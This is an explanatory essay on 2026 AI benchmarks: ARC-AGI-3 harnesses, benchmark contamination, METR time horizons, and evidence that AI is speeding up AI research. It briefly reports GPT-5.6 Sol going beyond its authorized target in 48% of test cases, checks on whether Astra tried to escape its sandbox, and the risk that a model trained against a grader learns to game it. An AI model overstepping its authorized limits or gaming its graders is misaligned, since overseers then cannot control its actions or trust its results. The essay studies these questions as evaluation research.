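In ARC Prize's game ls20, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and has a few keys to press. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the player has to travel across a map, put a symbol through a series of changes until it matches another object, and bring it to that object. The first level is a tutorial, which random key presses would win once in 355 tries. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

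The score depends on how many actions the player takes. Thinking is free. If *h* is the human baseline for a level (the median among people who finished it), an AI that takes *a* actions earns

(*h* / *a*)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above full marks. If the human figure is 10, an AI that also takes 10 actions gets 100% and one that takes 20 gets 25%. ARC Prize counts later levels more heavily, so that level 5 has five times the weight of level 1. Suppose an AI matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%, although it completed four levels out of five.

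Astra could therefore have scored 62.7% without winning 62.7% of the games. It could have finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human figure, or played some levels perfectly and failed others. The second explanation is more likely, because ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

The human results are also easy to misread. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists all 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and people finished the game in only 145 of them. Six of the 13 people who tried the game ls20 finished it. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public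 games.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, calls the launch claim of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result. That goes too far. ARC Prize published the rule and the data, and when it replaced the second-best player with the median player as its standard, scores rose by only half a percentage point. But momom2 is right that people who fail a level drop out of the baseline for it. The low scores at launch therefore made AI look further behind the average person than it was, and an AI that scores 100% today has done far better than the average person who sat the test.

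### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately minimal. The model can write notes to itself, but the harness discards its hidden reasoning after each move. OpenAI examined the harness in July and found that it also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, lets a model use the memory features its developer built. Astra's memory features keep its reasoning and condense its history. Neither harness contains advice about the games.

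The two famous figures are each the best of six runs at different levels of reasoning effort, and the best level was different for each. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. At "max", it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. With effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that this is 34 points above the best standard result. Remembering earlier thoughts evidently mattered more than thinking hard before each move.

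The network was the same in both cases, so Astra was able to work out nearly all the games. With the standard harness, it often failed because it lost its earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's review of 160 runs by two older models, both of which scored below 1%. Some of the errors diagnosed there may instead have come from the harness. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

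The adapter's settings are general ones that any customer can use, and Chollet considers such settings fair if testers report them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. People taking the test also kept their train of thought between moves, so the adapter makes Astra's conditions more like theirs in that respect. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the adapter solved the games for Astra.

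Still, ARC Prize thinks, with good reason, that a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness. Astra could have written down everything it needed, so its lower score partly measures how well it predicts which information it will need later. An agent needs that skill for any job too long to hold in memory.

Comparisons between models are easy to get wrong for the same reason. After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin notes that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far higher than Sol.

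The newer models have the same problem. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, the family that includes GPT-6.2 Astra, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% came from the adapter. With the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, so which model is ahead depends on the harness.

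### Why ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof

At least with the adapter, the top systems score so near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 that the test no longer separates them. By ARC Prize's definition, an AGI could learn any skill a human can, but the test's 135 small games with fixed rules cover very few of those skills. ARC Prize says the games do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

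ARC Prize's 2026 competition is another reason for caution. Entrants had tight computing limits, and their systems ran offline, so they could not use a frontier model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85%. According to Faisal, four teams passed it, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%.

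Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading system, which runs a compressed open model on a single graphics processor. It tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, higher than Astra with the standard harness, though on a different set of games. Hardly anyone would call this system more generally intelligent than Astra. Much of its score comes from design choices made by people who knew what the test would involve.

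### Ways a score can mislead

A model may have seen the test, or something very like it, during training. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. In its technical report, ARC Prize treats this as strong evidence that the training data included a good deal of ARC material. It is not evidence that Google had the private answers, but a model that recognizes a test has an advantage that the people who took the test lacked.

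Developers can also train for a test without seeing any of its questions. They have a model write and solve thousands of similar puzzles, check the answers by computer, and train the model on the correct solutions. ARC Prize believes that frontier models have had this kind of practice for the first two versions of its test, whether or not their developers intended it. The Nvidia team that won the 2025 competition openly used this method, scoring 24% with a small model that they trained on artificial puzzles and continued to train during the test. In this year's contest, Faisal reports, a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard after its makers trained it from scratch. ARC Prize has responded by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the 25 public ones and different in kind.

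A program with no intelligence can get a perfect score by cheating, that is, by getting the marks without doing the task. ARC Prize showed this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from people. This is one reason it keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. ARC Prize also watched for cheating when it let Astra write and run code during the games, and found no sign that Astra had tried to break out of its restricted environment.

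A harness can add far more than memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games this way, when the best verified score on the private games was under 8%. The team used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and counted the higher score. Such gains may not carry over from one game to another. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

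Benchmarks also tend to cover what AI does best, because test makers prefer tasks that a computer can mark and AI developers find those tasks easiest to train on. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, software can detect at once whether a player has finished a level, whereas someone has to judge whether a business report is any good. Astra's near-perfect score on the games and lower score on professional work are what one would expect if this bias is large.

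Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of Astra's published results after the launch, so launch-day scores are worth rechecking before quoting.

### The evidence that scores track something general

Results on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. If benchmarks measured only separate tricks, a model's result on one would be little help in predicting its result on another. ARC Prize's *Results* has 19 entries from July to November 2026 with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. They come in nearly the same order on both tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The four entries from November came out within two weeks of each other and are in the same order on both tests, so the correlation isn't only because newer models are better at everything.

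That is decent evidence but far from conclusive. Both tests come from the same organization, and the list doesn't show which harness produced each score. High scores in a wider range of subjects would be more convincing, and OpenAI reports two for Astra that have little to do with coloured grids: 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of computer security.

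ARC Prize also argues that its tests have predicted something useful. Models that don't reason at length before answering still score poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores first rose sharply with reasoning models such as o3, and in its technical report ARC Prize attributes the success of AI coding tools the following year to the abilities it was measuring. This is ARC Prize's judgement of its own test, though the order of events is consistent with it.

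A sceptic can explain the correlation without assuming any general ability. A company with enough money can buy practice in every field, so all its models' scores rise together. A new test that nobody has had time to prepare for would separate the two explanations. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test in March, when every frontier model scored below 1%, which favours the sceptic. Models released later did much better on private games they had not seen, but by then their developers knew the format, so this result is harder to interpret.

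For that reason, a model's score on the day a test appears is often better evidence of general ability than a higher score six months later. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require finding new ideas instead of applying known ones. Its first results will be better evidence than another 100% on the current games.

### Combining many tests into one number

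The research group Epoch AI uses the tendency of scores to rise together to build its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assigns each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *k*, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*))).

Epoch AI finds the values for each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty that best fit all the published scores at once. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. Because the method estimates both, it can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

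The formula also explains why a saturated test is of so little use. With a slope of 1, a model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, one 4 units above 98%, and one 6 units above 99.8%. Going from 2 to 4 units adds ten points, but going from 4 to 6 adds less than two. Something like this has happened to ARC-AGI-1, where ten entries on ARC Prize's list all have 98.5%. Two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2, scored 35% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

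Other composite indexes, such as the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, take a weighted average of scores on a chosen set of tests. Two indexes can therefore rank the same models differently even if both are calculated correctly. Suppose model A scores 98% in mathematics and 50% in office work, while model B scores 88% and 58%. If the two subjects count equally, A leads by 74 to 73. If office work counts twice as much, B leads by 68 to 66.

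Astra's results are so uneven that different indexes rate it differently. An average that gives professional work a large fixed weight will give Astra a lower score because it lost ground there. A fitted index like Epoch AI's has no fixed weights and estimates the single ability that best explains all the results, so one poor score among many excellent ones has less effect. That makes the fitted index steadier, but it can also hide a weakness that matters a great deal to an employer. Adding more tests won't fix this if nearly all of them are ones a computer can mark.

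## Does success on checkable problems carry over to open-ended work?

Researchers call a task verifiable if someone can check the result easily and reliably, as with a formal proof or a program that comes with tests. An open-ended task, such as choosing a research question or running a business, has no fixed answer and no automatic check. AI's record on verifiable tasks in 2026 is exceptionally strong, and Patel infers from it that AI will soon do AI research. Whether AI can do that research, or most other paid work, which is even less like mathematics, depends on how much of this success carries over to open-ended tasks.

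### What an automatic check makes possible

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and the training program adjusts the network to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. A model that proves a theorem once in 100 tries on average has about a 95% chance of finding at least one proof in 300 tries. It can learn from that proof even if nobody knew it beforehand, and then move on to harder theorems.

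Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review. For example, when a laboratory chooses a new direction, it may take years to find out whether the choice was good, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome.

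Developers could ask experts to grade the work instead, but that is slow. In *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a test of agents on physics research, graders assess each submission against a rubric, review the disputed criteria, and send any serious disagreement that remains to an adjudicator. Training would require many of these judgments. A second model could supply them quickly, but the model in training might learn to score higher without doing better work.

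### The 2026 results in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 open problems mathematicians discuss most were resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

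On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One paper settled whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. Another proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a result that the mathematician Tim Santens said he had thought was "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). A proof of the full hypothesis followed six weeks later.

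OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model fully solved roughly 6% of them. That is a great success in mathematics, because a wrong proof can be discarded once somebody finds the error, and the proof checker Lean finds errors automatically. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Of the others and their companions, OpenAI withdrew three within days and repaired 14. A business adviser who was right 6% of the time would be worthless if nobody could tell which advice was right.

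### What people contributed

People's share of the work varied. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that almost every October result came from a single agent working from a single prompt. Outsiders can't tell how much the prompts helped, because OpenAI published only ten of them. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, though the weaker Riemann result came from a different procedure and probably cost far more.

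People also supplied many of the methods. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that his favourite trick was to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, and that he had been surprised when it worked a few times. He found the same trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called those solutions deeply creative. It seems wrong to dismiss this as recombination, because good mathematicians spend much of their effort recognising that a known method fits an unlikely problem.

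People also posed the problems, a skill that Toby Ord saw little sign of in AI. His *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, written in August, argues that there are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would therefore never reach the interesting ones by going through them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without first generating all the bad ones.

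He also tries to measure how much of the work lies in posing the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits of information to state, the yes-or-no question behind it already contains 199 of them, and the answer adds one. This shows that a question can hold a lot of information, but information is a poor measure of difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis takes few bits to state, but people failed to prove it for 167 years.

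djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release the share was 21%. These figures don't support another, more common argument for playing down the results, that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a machine might hit on through long searches.

That finding does not affect Ord's argument, however. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, so mathematicians already thought every problem on the list was worth asking about. Even if AI solved them all, that would not show whether it can find new problems worth asking about.

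Mathematicians may soon have to find out whether AI's success on checkable problems carries over to open-ended work. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, warned in a series of posts that good open problems are becoming scarce because people and machines are using them up like a non-renewable resource. He added that anyone can invent a problem, such as computing a very distant digit of pi, but hardly any invented problems teach anybody anything. Work also remains after a problem is solved. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to emerge once people understood the new ideas in them, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well.

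### Agents that tried to do research

AI research is a natural place to look for the missing skills, but the usual tests of it don't measure them, because most give an agent a number to improve, such as the speed of a training run. A few developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and some of the papers were accepted. But peer review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

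Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided both problems. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' work. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect that a table of data has drifted from what a model expects. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

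| Reviewers' marks | Personas paper | Data-drift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing servers. But nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those the human authors had started with.

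The agents went wrong when their first ideas ran into trouble. The agent on the personas question planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and pointed out many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

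Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own answers to the same questions. The team discloses that several of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These weaknesses don't seem enough to explain the verdicts, since both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before anyone read them. When the team repeated the data-drift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, the model made most of the same mistakes. However, it overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the others had underspent.

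The failures are better established than their causes. Kirgis and colleagues attribute them partly to a lack of creativity, but the personas paper got its highest mark for originality. Some of the co-authors blame poor reasoning, or a tendency to stick to an early belief. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever happened, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative claim.

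Stronger models have come out since, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. Newsroom America reports that in more recent tests, in November, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

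### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, seems to give a more encouraging picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is how long a skilled person takes, and the AI itself is usually several times faster. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

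1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the horizon and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra completes tasks that would take a person about a working week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

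The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Estimates are least reliable for long tasks. Even after METR enlarged its suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that measuring these abilities is getting harder.

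Making a task ten times longer doesn't always make it harder by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier growth look less impressive, but it matters little for this year's growth, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes.

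### Why half the time is not good enough

A model with a one-week horizon cannot reliably complete a week's work. If *b* in the formula is 1 and the horizon is 40 hours, the model will succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. For tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. Cotra's post similarly reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

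What an employer gains from such a model depends on the cost of checking. Suppose checking a result takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would need to do the task, the check catches every failure, and the person redoes whatever fails. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the person still has to do

*c* + (1 − *p*)

of the original work. At 50% reliability and with a test that takes 2% of the time, that is 52%, so the model saves almost half. If an expert needs 40% of the time to judge the result, as may well happen with a strategy paper, the figure is 90% and the model is hardly worth using. Reliability would have to rise to 90% before the expert saved half. The same model can therefore transform programming and make little difference to consulting, even if it is equally good at both.

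### From test tasks to real jobs

METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and it times people who are new to each task. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

Evidence from inside the companies is consistent with this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the METR-based time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

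Part of that difference comes from comparing different people. An employee who knows the company's code may finish in an hour a job that would take METR's newcomer most of a day, so the same job counts as shorter. But this should not make the gap grow over time, and Naam finds that it is growing. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because four months is a short period and Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of ability.

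Agents do complete some real projects. In an earlier experiment by members of Kirgis's team, an agent built and published an iPhone app. As with METR's tasks, anyone can check the result, in this case by seeing whether the app runs, but that doesn't show whether it was worth building. OpenAI calls Astra the best model in the world at operating a computer. It also reports that Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a test built around difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. That restraint makes it safer to delegate to Astra, but Astra still lost ground on GDPval-AA v2, the test of professional work.

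### Three explanations of the gap

Higher reasoning effort visibly improved the agents' papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and GPT-5.6 Sol tested its detector on real data, where its predecessor had relied almost entirely on artificial data. Open-ended work may therefore simply be harder, and AI may master it later in the same way as checkable problems. If real work lags METR's tasks by a factor of 33 and both double every 3.6 months, real work is only about 18 months behind. But Naam found that the two are not growing at the same rate. If that continues, the delay will get longer with each model.

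A second possibility is that models lack judgement because nobody has been able to train them in it. Ord makes this point about mathematical questions, for which there is no good benchmark and so no good reward. This would explain why an agent can run hundreds of experiments correctly without noticing that they are the wrong ones.

The third explanation is that current models lack some ability, such as learning from experience, that more training of this kind won't supply. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which three frontier models played a complex board game 30 times, with a scratchpad for lessons learned, and did not improve. A game has a clear score, so the lack of a way to check results can't fully explain that failure. Their own agents also forgot rules they had acknowledged days earlier.

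Long projects tend to be hard to judge, but METR's results partly separate length from difficulty of checking. Astra can complete some checkable software tasks that take a person a week, while models fall short at scoring philosophical arguments, a much shorter job with no agreed answer. If the main obstacle were an inability to learn or remember over a long job, we would expect models to do better on the shorter one. This favours the second explanation, though a week is too short to rule out the third for work that takes months to learn. The unspent budgets and broken page limits look more like ordinary lag, because a computer can check both and developers can easily train for them.

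Kirgis's team could learn more by repeating its experiment with each generation of models on new unpublished papers. Steady improvement, including in fields where nobody has built practice tasks, would point to a lag. If the cause is missing training signals, progress should be patchy, with a jump in each field soon after someone builds a reliable grader. The AI reviewers that rejected the agents' papers might become such a grader for AI research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Someone needs to test the reviewers on a mixture of good and bad papers. If agents had reliable graders and plenty of practice and still abandoned good ideas after a few hours, the case for a missing ability would be much stronger.

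Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because AI is already so good at the checkable part, which is proving things. Mathematicians could mix new questions from AI with new questions from people, remove the names, and see which ones specialists choose to work on over the next year or two. If models trained only on proofs also produce good questions, their skill will have carried over by itself. If they do so only after developers train them on specialists' choices, they had lacked that training signal.

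## Is AI speeding up its own development, and will the speed-up compound?

The agents in Kirgis's experiment wrote bad papers but did all the engineering, so AI can make human researchers faster even if it can't yet choose good questions for them. It is still unclear how much faster, and whether the gains will lead to recursive self-improvement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks (August 12 to October 29, 2026) examining Anthropic's internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown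 calls* (2026), METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it free use of their models.

METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself, but it saw their scores and when most employees got access to them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this among the most useful data in the assessment. The access dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it.

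Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the evidence that METR could publish concerns AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore gained about as much in the past year as they used to gain in two. But Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the way the scale works.

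The index's units are arbitrary, so a rise from 150 to 155 points may not represent the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 135. Steady progress will look like acceleration if each point represents a smaller improvement at the top of the scale, and a real acceleration will look smaller if each point there represents a larger one. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. That range is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval.

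The estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Some of the rise may be a single jump, since Anthropic's Mythos models scored much higher than its earlier Opus models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this jump could explain the whole rise if only public models are counted. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. On that reading, the lasting speed-up is real but smaller than METR's headline figure.

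### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

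METR controlled its own conclusions and criticized the redactions, although it said it might lose access to companies in future for such criticism. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. There is little reason to doubt METR's honesty, but the 80% is a judgement by a few people about evidence that hardly anyone else can examine, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

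The blogger nostalgebraist recently proposed a different cause in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. AI agents were too weak at the time to have sped up anyone's research. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025, perhaps because it benefited from the same method a year later. The frontier isn't moving at four times its original pace, as it should be if AI had since added a second doubling.

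METR could accept part of this, since it already thinks AI was not the main cause at first. The two accounts differ over what has kept the pace up since then. OpenAI's example shows that an ordinary change of method can double the growth rate of a company's scores for more than a year, so the public data are consistent with a figure much lower than 80%. METR's argument for the higher figure depends on material that Anthropic redacted.

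### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that later training mostly puts that intelligence to use (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and perfect prediction would score 0.

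OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives average losses per token of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the later model 47%.

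Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the new rate, or in roughly three years at the old one. But nobody knows which abilities will appear at that level, just as nobody predicted which ones would appear at 0.76.

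The record has technical weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can change the average per token, and that OpenAI admits its sample is small. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

A larger problem is that loss leaves out much of what makes models useful. It barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period by training models to reason, and Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on that stage of training. Techkoll reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also says large-scale reinforcement learning greatly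 raised scores on the Epoch index but hardly changed loss.

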